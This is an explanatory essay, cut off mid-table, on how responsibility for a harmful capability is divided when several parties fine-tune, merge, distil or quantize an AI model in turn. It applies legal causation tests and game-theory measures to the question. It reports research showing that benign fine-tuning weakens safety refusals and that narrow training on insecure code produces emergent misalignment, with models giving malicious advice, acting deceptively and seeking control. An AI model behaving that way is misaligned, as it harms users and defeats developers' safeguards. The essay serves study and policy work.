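# Who is responsible for a harmful capability when several parties modify an AI model in turn

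## How models pass from one party to another

Other parties often modify a large AI model after the organisation that trained it has released it. A software firm may train a published language model further on medical questions and put the result online. A hobbyist may then merge that model with another and publish the merged version, which a third person may compress so that it runs on a laptop. If the final model helps someone do harm and the original would have refused, people disagree about who is responsible. Lawmakers face the same problem before any harm has occurred, because they have to decide who must test a model.

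The party that trained the original model is the *first developer*, and its model is the *base model*. A *modifier* is any later party that changes a model it did not train, and the successive changes make up a *modification chain*. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes modifiers as numerous and spread around the world, ranging from individuals to large corporations. Most do something useful, because first developers rarely have the staff or sector knowledge to adapt a model to every trade. But a modifier can also increase a model's risk, even without meaning to, by making it more capable or by weakening its safety features.

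### Weights, and who can change them

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in that arithmetic that stay the same from one input to the next. Training adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit the training data. The weights hold both the model's capabilities and its tendency to refuse certain requests. The effects of safety training are not stored separately, so a developer cannot lock them before handing over the rest of the model.

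A model's weights are numbers stored in a file. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone with a copy can change these numbers, and free software exists for making useful changes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) contrasts open models, whose weights are available to the public, with closed ones, which the public can use through a chatbot or a programming interface but whose weights are hidden.

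Some companies with closed models sell fine-tuning (further training) through their interface. The customer uploads example conversations, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the customer can query the resulting model but never receives its weights. The company can therefore screen the examples, test the tuned model before switching it on, monitor how the customer uses it and shut it down. A first developer who has published the weights can do none of this. It usually does not know who the modifiers are, and it cannot recall the copies. Under a rule requiring first developers to police later changes, a company that hosts its model would have to keep supervising it, while a developer that releases weights would have to do nearly all the work before release.

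### Four kinds of modification

**Fine-tuning** continues the training of an existing model on new data, usually far less data than the base model was trained on. To save computing resources, a modifier can leave the original weights frozen and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. For example, a weight matrix $W$ of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of changing $W$, the modifier trains two thin matrices, $U$ (4,096 by 16) and $V$ (16 by 4,096), and runs the model with $W + UV$. The product $UV$ has the same shape as $W$, but $U$ and $V$ together contain only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as $W$. The adapter's owner can share it as a small separate file or add it permanently to $W$.

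**Merging** combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, with no training at all. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, which presents a tool for detecting a model's ancestry from its weights, give the formula for one common method:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i (W_i - W_0)$$

Here $W_0$ is the shared base model, each $W_i$ is a fine-tune of it, and $\lambda_i$ is the share that the person merging chooses for that fine-tune. The merge scales the changes each fine-tune made and adds them to the base. The parents in a typical merge are already very similar. Bin Adil and Aamir put the cosine similarity between the parents' weights at 0.99 or more, where 1 means that two sets of numbers point in exactly the same direction.

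**Distillation** trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. The modifier sends the larger model many prompts and uses its answers as training data. This doesn't require access to the larger model's weights, so it also works on closed models. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank distillation as the heaviest form of customisation, above fine-tuning. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who supplies and uses open models, counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights, which excludes a model trained from scratch on another's answers. Because such a model inherits no weights, inspecting its weights will not reveal the distillation, as Bin Adil and Aamir concede.

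**Quantization** stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels, typically with a separate scale for each small block of weights. This shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, with its full-precision parent. The copy took up 4.4 gigabytes, while a model of that size normally takes about 15. Its sampled weights had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the parent's, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. People rarely build further on a quantized model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that 99.41% of the quantized models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had no descendants there.

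### How many derived models exist

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, up from the 1.86 million that Laufer and colleagues had analysed in 2025. It is harder to tell how many of these descend from another model. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the records of all 2.56 million models on the site on 3 February 2026 and linked each to its parent wherever the uploader had named one. Their network has 685,139 models, including 61,386 base models, 243,502 fine-tunes, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges. Distilled models have no category of their own, and the categories add up to slightly more than the total, presumably because some models count under two of them.

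Those figures depend on uploaders filling in an optional field that nobody checks. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent. Some of these models have no parent, but the network must be missing many links.

Counts of the models derived from a single family vary widely. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, is now the most popular starting point, with its share of new fine-tunes and adapters rising from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset of counts by organisation, records 134,553 Qwen derivatives, seven in ten of them adapters. Hugging Face's own autumn report counted more than 170,000, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were more than 300,000, but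 it may be including models outside Hugging Face or using a wider definition of a derivative.

Most chains are short. In the network that Wei and colleagues built, only 29,286 models have both a parent and at least one descendant, so most derived models have no descendants. Laufer and colleagues, looking at fine-tuning alone, found 191,072 parent-and-child links, 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 of four. One of their examples is a family of 147 models derived from IBM's Granite 3.1. The base model has eighteen direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own, yet the family reaches a fifth generation. A few chains are much longer. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found one chain 40 steps deep, although most models were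 within two steps of a root. About 90% of the models descended from 161 base models, so a flaw or a dangerous ability in one base model can turn up in hundreds of descendants.

All these counts track only weights. Models also depend on one another through data, as when one model writes or grades the training examples for the next. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) tried to recover such dependencies from public documents and found 409 upstream artifacts behind a single model, Olmo 3 Instruct, in chains up to eight steps deep. Some links also have no person paying attention to them. According to 凤凰网, about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026 (counting models, datasets and small applications) came from software labelled as an AI agent.

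### Measuring the size of a change by its compute

Regulators who want to tell large changes from small ones have mostly reached for *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training or modifying a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A rule of thumb gives a decent estimate from two facts about a training run:

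$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three quarters of an English word. To process one token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change each parameter takes about four more. The estimate ignores some smaller computations that grow with the length of the text, but the omission hardly matters when comparing runs that differ by a factor of a million.

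Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter takes closer to 4 operations per parameter per token than 6, because the software does not have to compute changes to the frozen weights. Merging involves no tokens, so the formula does not apply. The formula can be used for distillation, but it does not specify whether the student's total should include running the teacher to produce the answers, which takes about two operations per teacher parameter per token.

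### An example with four parties

Suppose A trains a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and releases the weights. B downloads them and fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens. C merges B's model with another fine-tune of A's model that C found online. D quantizes the merged model to 4 bits and publishes it. A user then asks D's version for help with a cyberattack and gets it, although A's model had refused the same request.

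| Party | Step | Compute (FLOP) | Share of A's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | trains the base model | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ | all of it |
| B | fine-tunes on 10 million tokens | $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ | about one part in 1.5 million |
| C | merges two fine-tunes | a few times $10^{10}$ | less than one part in a trillion |
| D | rounds the weights to 4 bits | a few times $10^{10}$ | less than one part in a trillion |

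The figures for A and B come from the formula. Those for C and D assume a few operations per weight, which holds for plain averaging and plain rounding, but some quantization methods also run sample text through the model and require more computation. If A's training had taken a hundred days, B's would have taken about six seconds on the same machines.

The chain is realistic. In late October 2026, one of the trending models on Hugging Face had 1.73 million downloads and a name that included "Qwen3.8-27B", "Uncensored" and "GGUF". Qwen3.8-27B is Alibaba's model, but someone else made this upload. GGUF is a file format that people mostly use for quantized models.

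### Three meanings of "responsible"

One of the four parties can be responsible in the sense that it had duties before any harm occurred, such as testing the model, documenting it and reporting problems. The European Union's AI Act places such duties on the *provider*, the party that puts a model or system on the market. The Act has a special set for providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can do a wide range of tasks. As Williams and colleagues summarise them, these providers must give certain users of their models information and documentation. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it and protect it against cyberattack. A provider that neglects these duties breaks the law even if no harm occurs.

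Being responsible can also mean owing compensation for harm, which lawyers call liability. Or it can mean being to blame, either for intending the harm or for being careless about a danger that a sensible person would have noticed. Liability depends on blame in a negligence claim, but a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product however careful it was. Hacker and Holweg warn that regulatory duties and liability may diverge for companies that modify models. They want the law to align the two, so that a modifier who counts as a new provider under the AI Act also counts as a new manufacturer under EU product liability law.

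In the example, the three can easily fall on different parties. Suppose B trained the refusals out on purpose, C chose B's model because it wrote good fiction, and D is a small company that compresses popular models and offers them to customers. The duty to test and document stays with A, because B used far less than one third of the original model's training compute, the threshold at which the EU would treat B as the provider of a new model. The blame is mostly B's. But the victim may never find B, who could be anonymous, and will probably look first to D, whose name is on the file that caused the harm.

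Small changes to the facts would shift the blame. If B had used harmless customer-service transcripts and weakened the refusals by accident, B would at most be at fault for skipping a test. If C's other ingredient had been labeled "uncensored", C would look worse than B. The compute in the table would not change in either case, so a rule that bases duties on compute would give the same answer each time.

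Hacker and Holweg regard a customised model's output as the joint work of its developer and its customiser, with the customiser's part growing as the changes go deeper. This view is harder to apply to four parties than to two, because B's changes reach the user only through C's merge. If C merged the two fine-tunes in equal shares, the model that D compressed contained half of every change B made to the weights and half of the other fine-tune's changes.

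## What it means for a modification to cause a harmful capability

Courts in English-speaking legal systems usually split the question of cause into two parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes. Cause in fact concerns whether an act contributed to a harm. Proximate cause, or legal cause, excludes responsibility for contributions that were too remote or too hard to foresee. Both matter when several parties modify a model in turn, because nearly all of them contributed something and the dispute is mostly about whose contribution should count.

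In the example of A, B, C and D, in which D's file helped a user with a cyberattack, let E be the maker of the other fine-tune in C's merge.

### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. A's training seems to qualify easily as a cause, since none of the later files would exist without the base model. D's compression qualifies if the user's laptop could not have run the full-size model, but not if the user would have downloaded C's version instead. C's merge qualifies if D would otherwise have compressed a model that still refused. B's fine-tuning qualifies if E left the refusals intact, because the merged model would then have refused without B's contribution.

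The test therefore tends to count everyone as a cause, and it cannot rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Spanish Armada, whose defeat probably depended on timber in Scotland and on oxygen in the air over England. A modified model's harmful capability likewise depends on parties such as the chip maker and the website that hosted the files.

The answers also rest on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose someone destroys the life preserver on a tug, and a crewman falls overboard and drowns. Nobody can be sure that a shipmate would have thrown the life preserver in time. Similarly, a user whom A's model refused might have given up, or might have reworded the request until the model complied. To prove that B's change made a difference, someone has to show that the user would not have got past the refusal.

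It is also not obvious what to assume would have happened without the act. If B had not done this fine-tune, it might have trained A's model on better data, or it might have started from another company's model and produced the same result. In the second case, even A is not a but-for cause. Lawyers sometimes narrow the question by changing only what made the act careless. If D's fault was publishing without a test, they ask whether a test would have revealed the problem and kept D from publishing.

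### Two sufficient causes and the NESS test

Suppose that B and E had both removed the refusals, and that either fine-tune alone would have made C's merge comply. Undoing only one of the fine-tunes would not have prevented the harm, so neither is a but-for cause. The same problem arises in law when two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, join and burn it down. Courts reject the conclusion that neither fire caused the loss.

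The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a remedy in 1985. Under his test, a condition caused a result if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, or NESS. This means that some set of conditions that actually existed was enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without that condition. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* notes that the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré had already developed a largely identical test. Fumerton and Kress (2001) write in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars nonetheless think Wright improved on Hart and Honoré's account.

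B is a cause under this test. A's model, B's fine-tune, C's merging, D's publication and the user's request are together enough for the harm, even without E's change to the refusals, but the other four are not enough without B's fine-tune. The same reasoning makes E a cause.

Every member of the set must be present in the actual case. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, illustrate this with a victim who drinks a poison that would kill her within hours, but is beheaded with an axe before it takes effect. The poison did not cause her death. Likewise, someone else's uncensored model that the user would have tried next is not a cause if the user never opened it. A's excuse that B could have started from another company's model fails for the same reason, because B actually used A's model.

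Wright and Puppe want lawyers to use the word "cause" only for this factual question and to argue about responsibility separately. That seems right for model chains, because A, B, C, D, E and the user are all still causes under the NESS test.

### Intervening acts and foreseeability

A later person's act can break the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm. For this to happen in Anglo-American law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later person must be a responsible agent who acts voluntarily, for motives the earlier party did not supply. They must also be seriously culpable, which usually means they intended the harm, though recklessness is sometimes enough and negligence is not.

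C and D therefore do not relieve B of responsibility if they were only careless. B may well relieve A of responsibility if B removed the refusals so that people could do harm with the model. But the user who planned the cyberattack meets these conditions better than anyone, so the rule, applied strictly, would relieve B, C and D as well as A. That is hard to accept if B advertised the model as uncensored.

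Some jurisdictions avoid this result by considering whether the earlier party could have foreseen the intervening act. Grady (2013) explains in *Causation and Foreseeability* that a negligent defendant in the United States is not liable for an accident that was not reasonably foreseeable. B could easily foresee that some users would misuse an uncensored model. A could also foresee B's modification, because an upload labelled "Uncensored" can be among the trending models on Hugging Face.

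Foreseeability may be too broad a test, because almost any harm is foreseeable if described loosely enough. A stricter test requires the harm to fall within the risk that made the act careless. Dropping a can of nitroglycerin is careless because the nitroglycerin may explode. If the can instead cuts someone's toe and the person bleeds to death, the death falls outside that risk.

Suppose B fine-tuned A's model on medical questions and carelessly failed to check the doses it recommends, and the training also unintentionally weakened the model's refusals about hacking. A resulting cyberattack lies outside the risk that made B's conduct careless, which gives B a defence. This defence weakens as people learn more about fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg cite evidence that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in significant and unexpected ways. Once fine-tuners can be expected to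 know that, a general loss of safeguards is one of the risks they should check for.

### Degrees of responsibility

All these tests give a yes or a no. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number instead:

$$\text{degree of responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one act. An act that did not contribute has degree 0. The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, every winning vote was decisive, so $k = 0$ and each of those voters has degree 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five people would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so $k = 5$ and each voter has degree 1/6.

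In the model chain, B has a degree of responsibility of 1 if only B removed the model's refusals. If E also removed them, B and E each have degree 1/2, because undoing one fine-tune would make the other decisive. A can have degree 1 in either case. The degrees need not add up to 1, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages.

Responsibility is harder to assign when contributions differ in size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter controls a block of eight votes and has a degree of responsibility of 1. Another voter has a degree of 1/2 because that vote becomes critical only if, for example, the larger voter splits the block four and four. A merge that takes 80% of its changes from one model and 20% from another is similar.

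Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. But it gives an awkward result for modifiers, because B's degree of responsibility falls by half when E does the same thing, even though B's conduct is unchanged.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of the formula, but their second measure, blame, accounts for knowledge. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should have expected before acting, given what they knew or ought to have known. In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree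 of blame 1/10.

Suppose that, on the evidence available to B, one in twenty customer-service fine-tunes weakens refusals. If B's fine-tune does weaken them, B's degree of responsibility is 1 but B's degree of blame is 1/20. If B used a method that almost always removes refusals, both numbers are close to 1.

### Adding an ability, bringing it out or removing a safeguard

When a base model gives no help with an attack and a modified version does, the modifier may have done any of three things, and the user cannot tell which.

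The modifier may have added the ability. Suppose B trained the model on a private collection of attack code unlike anything in A's data, and the model can now write attacks that no prompt would have elicited from the base model. A's training is still a NESS cause because it supplied the general programming skill, but only in the way that a lathe maker's work is a cause of an illegal gun someone makes on the lathe.

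The modifier, B, may instead have brought out an ability the model already had. A's base model might have produced a working attack once in fifty tries, or only for someone who knew how to phrase the request. If B then trained it on ordinary programming problems and it began producing working attacks reliably, A and B both contributed to the ability itself.

In the remaining case, the modifier removed a safeguard. If B's 10 million tokens contain nothing about hacking, the model must have learned what it knows about attacks from A's 15 trillion. Philosophers call removing a safeguard *double prevention*, because B prevented something that would have prevented the harm. The usual example is a person who stops a lifeguard from saving a swimmer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts often treat that person as the cause of the drowning. In some cases, though, they regard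 the act as merely allowing the harm, and the person is not liable without a special duty.

The classification matters when B and E both removed the refusals. If two people light separate fires, either of which would have burned down a house, both are liable. But courts mostly hold neither person liable when each disables a safeguard and either act alone would have been enough to allow the harm. B and E could therefore do better in court by saying they removed a refusal than by saying they trained the model to comply. Both descriptions may fit a fine-tuning run equally well, because it makes a single set of changes to the model's weights.

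### When two changes interact

Two changes can also have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose testers put the same dangerous requests to four versions of the model. Adding E's fine-tune counts here as C's change. The base model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, the model with only B's change 10%, the model with only C's change 12%, and the model with both 60%. Separately, the changes add 8 and 10 percentage points, but together they add 58, so the remaining 40 points come from the combination.

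Crediting each party with the rise at its own step makes the division of the 58 points depend on who went first.

| Order of the changes | B's share (points) | C's share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| B first, then C | 8 | 50 |
| C first, then B | 48 | 10 |
| Average of the two orders | 28 | 30 |

The last row is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each party's contribution over every possible order. With two parties, each gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction, so B gets 8 + 20 and C gets 10 + 20. The shares always add up to the total, and nobody gains by going early or late. But someone has to build and test every combination of changes, which for ten modifiers means 1,024 models.

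The result also depends on which parties are counted as participants. The table treats A's model as a fixed background that accounts for the remaining 2 points. If A is instead a third participant, and every combination without A scores zero because there is no model, the same method gives A about 24 points, B about 17 and C about 18, for a total of 60. A's share goes from 2 points to the largest of the three, although the measurements are the same. The calculation provides no basis for deciding whether to treat a first developer as part of the background.

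A fair division of responsibility after the event is a poor guide to what anyone should have done beforehand. Parfit (1984) shows this with a rescue example in *Reasons and Persons*. Four people are enough to save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth person could either join them or save ten other people alone. If each rescuer counts an equal share of the total, the fifth should join, because their share would be twenty lives rather than ten. But then ten people die needlessly. Parfit concludes that people should consider the difference their act makes.

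By that standard, C's modification accounts for 50 points, whatever its Shapley share, because B's model was already at 10% when C picked it up. C could have tested the merged model, but B could not because it did not yet exist. This is a good reason to consider the actual order. If the actual order decided everything, however, early modifiers would escape responsibility for almost any change that became dangerous only in combination with later ones.

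### The argument that the last modifier is responsible

The simplest rule would hold D responsible for whatever D publishes, partly because only D released the file that produced the harmful answer. The rounding may still have had no effect on that answer. If C's uncompressed merge gives the same help, D gave more people access to a capability that already existed.

The next premise, that only D could test the final model, is hard to dispute. D could easily send the compressed model a few hundred dangerous requests and count the refusals, but finding out whether its answers would work in a real attack takes expertise that a hobbyist or small firm may not have. The premise therefore supports a duty to run the refusal test, and it reflects badly on D if D skipped it.

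The argument also depends on the premise that the last party to make a free choice takes on all the responsibility. The common law once had a similar rule. When several attackers, acting separately, mortally wounded the same person one after another, only the last counted as the legal cause of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the rules that courts adopted for policy reasons, not to track causation. Normally, when several wrongful acts are each necessary for a harm, each wrongdoer is fully liable.

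The user, not D, made the last free choice. Someone who stops tracing the cause at D because the user is untraceable or has no money is arguing about whom it is practical to pursue, not about causation.

### The argument that the first developer is responsible

The case against A usually starts from the premise that none of the later models would exist without A's. Hacker and Holweg point out that if causal contribution were enough for liability, even the electricity provider would be liable.

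A better premise is that the dangerous ability came from A's training. This is true if B only removed the refusals and did not add the ability. It is then a serious reason to hold A responsible, since A chose the training data and could have left some of it out. A would probably reply that skill at finding security flaws is hard to separate from skill at fixing them, so leaving out the dangerous material would have made the model worse at legitimate work.

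The critic then adds that A could foresee what B would do. This is almost certainly true for a popular model with published weights. A therefore can't claim to have been surprised, but this does not yet show that A did anything wrong, just as a car maker isn't at fault merely because it can foresee that some drivers will speed. To show that A was at fault, the critic has to name something A should have done differently, such as keeping the weights private, and show that it would have prevented the harm without sacrificing too much.

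Finally, A may have been able to prevent the harm more cheaply than thousands of modifiers could. This might justify placing duties on A, but the argument is about incentives, not causation. It comes from the economic view of liability, under which the party who can avoid a harm most cheaply need not have caused it.

### Rerunning the harmful request on the base model

Hacker and Holweg propose testing whether a modification caused the harm. When a modified model does harm, testers would give the same request to a preserved copy of the base model. If the base model produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, its developer would be liable; otherwise, the modifier alone would be. If both contributed, for instance because the modifier made an existing risk worse, they may be jointly liable.

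One proposal is a voluntary repository for reference copies of models, each of which would take up gigabytes to terabytes. A new law could presume that a developer's model was at fault if the developer had not deposited a copy. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing evidence to a neutral third party, without publishing the model.

The method works well for one of their own examples, a chatbot that assesses eligibility for car insurance and discriminates against some customers. If the original model treats the same applicants fairly, the fault most likely lies in the company's historical data, and the company has little reason to object to paying.

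Rerunning the request on the base model works much less well for a latent capability, meaning one that the model has but does not normally show. If A's model can write the attack but refuses, the rerun produces a refusal and B, the modifier, takes all the responsibility. The result would be the same if the capability had come entirely from B's modification. To tell these cases apart, testers would have to get past the base model's refusals by rewording the request many times or briefly fine-tuning their own copy. They would then need a rule for how much effort is fair, since any model can learn almost anything with enough training.

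The proposal also gives no clear answer when changes interact. In the example with 2%, 10%, 12% and 60%, a rerun on the base model gives harmful answers 2% of the time. Testers who try 50 times have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful answer, while those who try 1,000 times would expect to see about 20. A could therefore be cleared after a short test but liable after a long one. Testing for statistical significance doesn't solve this, because it shows that a rate is probably above zero, but not whether it is high enough to matter.

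Comparing the base model with the final model also cannot divide responsibility between B and C. Hacker and Holweg say that their comparative testing works for any number of participants, and testers could rerun the request on each version in the chain. They would find 10% after B and 60% after C, which makes C look responsible for nearly everything. To discover that C's change alone does little, they would have to test it without B's change, on a model that nobody in the chain released.

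### Many changes too small to notice

Interactions between modifications at least produce an effect large enough to detect. Suppose instead that a thousand modifiers each contribute 0.058 percentage points to the rise from 2% to 60%. To detect a single step from 2% to 2.058% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change), testers would need more than 900,000 answers each from the models before and after the modification, so every modifier could truthfully report that testing had found no difference.

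Parfit devised a case with this structure. A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end of the day every victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse.

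Parfit thinks it absurd that these "Harmless Torturers" do nothing wrong. One explanation of why they act wrongly is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a tiny amount to a thousand people's suffering, and the sum is large. The other is that each torturer belongs to a group that together inflicts great pain. Parfit accepts that unnoticeable harms exist but prefers the second explanation, because many people reject the first. They think a lone torturer who gave each machine one turn, when the victims were already in pain from natural causes, would do nothing wrong. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that people should not ignore such effects but finds Parfit's three main arguments for this highly questionable.

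The group explanation applies only to some modifiers, because Parfit's version requires each member to know the relevant facts and believe that enough of the others will act too. People who work openly on successive uncensored versions of a model might meet that condition. A translator, a game designer and a hospital that fine-tune the same model one after another do not, even if their changes add up to the same 58 points.

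The first explanation is less controversial for models than for pain, because the harm is not really imperceptible. A rise of 0.058 percentage points changes nothing for most users but gives a few a complete harmful answer. Dismissing that rise is closer to another mistake Parfit describes, ignoring very small chances that people take a great many times. An engineer would make the same mistake by dismissing a one-in-a-million daily risk of catastrophe in each component of a nuclear reactor. If a million people each made one dangerous request to the model, a single modifier's increase of 0.058 percentage points would lead to about 580 more harmful answers.

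## What each kind of modification does to capabilities and safeguards

In the four-party example, A's training used about 1.5 million times as much compute as B's fine-tuning. Even that little fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour, sometimes in ways the modifier did not intend.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss:

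$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $D$ is the modifier's dataset, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the answer the modifier wants, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer. The loss falls as the wanted answers become more probable. If B's data consist of recipes and customer emails, the loss doesn't depend on how the model answers a request for help with a cyberattack, so training can change the model's refusals without penalty. Training probably also makes refusals less likely, because in nearly every ordinary example the assistant does what the user asked.

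*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) is the classic demonstration that fine-tuning on everyday data can weaken a model's safeguards. Qi's team fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They tested each model on a set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. With Alpaca, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. The increase for GPT-3.5 Turbo was uneven across types of harm, so a modifier who tested only one type could have missed most of it.

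Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so its compute as a share of the original training compute is the ratio of tokens. Alpaca has 52,000 examples of roughly 100 tokens each, so one pass through them is about 5 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion, which makes the share about one part in 400,000. Five million tokens is about as much text as forty novels, which is enough to teach a model a narrow subject. But the refusals weakened even though Alpaca and Dolly contain no examples that teach a model to do harm.

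Both of those models are old, but researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes later work showing that the choice of harmless examples affects a model's safety. Two companies could therefore use the same amount of compute to train on equally innocent data and end up with models that differ in safety, and neither would know without testing. Qi's team also warned that someone could deliberately pick the harmless-looking data that does the most damage. Someone reading the dataset would have trouble telling whether the choice was deliberate or careless.

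Well-meaning modifiers have easy ways to limit the damage. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), which studied the instructions that accompany each prompt, recommends leaving safety instructions out during fine-tuning and restoring them when people use the model. If the training examples all carry the safety instructions, the model learns to be more compliant in the same setting where those instructions are meant to work. Remedies like this count against B in a negligence claim, because B could have reduced the risk with almost no effort.

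### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made them behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's code contained security holes that the user had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model from Alibaba.

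In the controls, secure code had no such effect. Neither did insecure code when the user had requested it for an educational purpose, as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes in its summary of the work. So the same flawed code can be harmless or damaging as training data, depending on the request that comes before it. A reviewer who looked only at the answers in B's dataset could not tell whether the code was harmless or damaging.

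This fine-tuning takes very little compute. If each example is 500 tokens long, 6,000 examples would total 3 million tokens, about one six-millionth of the 18 trillion Alibaba used to train the Qwen2.5 models. The fine-tuning can also involve very few adjustable weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families and sizes, even with a single rank-1 adapter. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix described earlier, such an adapter has 8,192 numbers, or 0.05% as many as the matrix.

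*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also distinguishes this failure from the weakening that Qi's team measured. A model that has lost its refusals helps with harmful requests, whereas a misaligned model may respond harmfully to innocent ones. The training data seem to affect the kind of harm. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations.

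Nobody has settled why such narrow data have such broad effects. One explanation, reported in *Follow the Gradient*, is that different misaligned fine-tunes converge on a shared internal representation of general misalignment. On this account, general misalignment is a more stable solution for training than misalignment confined to code, and it fits the training data with less loss. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect mainly to the narrow fine-tuning eroding the first developer's safety training. The evidence for each explanation comes from a different mix of data and models, so we cannot use the existing experiments to choose between them.

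The answer would matter in a dispute between A and B. If fine-tuning weakens shallow safety training and exposes behaviour that A's model had learned from its original data, A contributed both the behaviour and the shallow safeguard. If fine-tuning creates new behaviour, the case against B is stronger.

A later modifier may try to repair the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. More of this second training lowered the rate of misaligned answers on the standard test, and after 10,000 examples GPT-4o's rate was close to zero. But when the researchers added a system prompt about coding (standing instructions that come before the user's messages), the same model showed substantial misalignment on two of the eight test questions. They replicated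 the result on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model.

Suppose B trained the model on insecure code, and C noticed the problem and added the 10,000 examples, after which the model passed the standard test. D then sells the model as a coding assistant and tells it so in the system prompt. The misbehaviour can return in D's product, although D changed no weights and C did what most people would consider responsible. B is still a cause, because the fault came from B's data. But C's repair also made the fault harder for D to find, because D would have to test with prompts that resemble B's data, which D has never seen.

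### Quantization

Quantization involves no training data and is done only to save space, so any change in behaviour is a side effect of rounding. The table shows six weights from one block. To store them in 4 bits, the software divides each weight by a scale of 0.1 and rounds the result to a whole number from −7 to 7. Multiplying that number by 0.1 gives an approximation of the original weight. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127 and the scale is about 0.0055.

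| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
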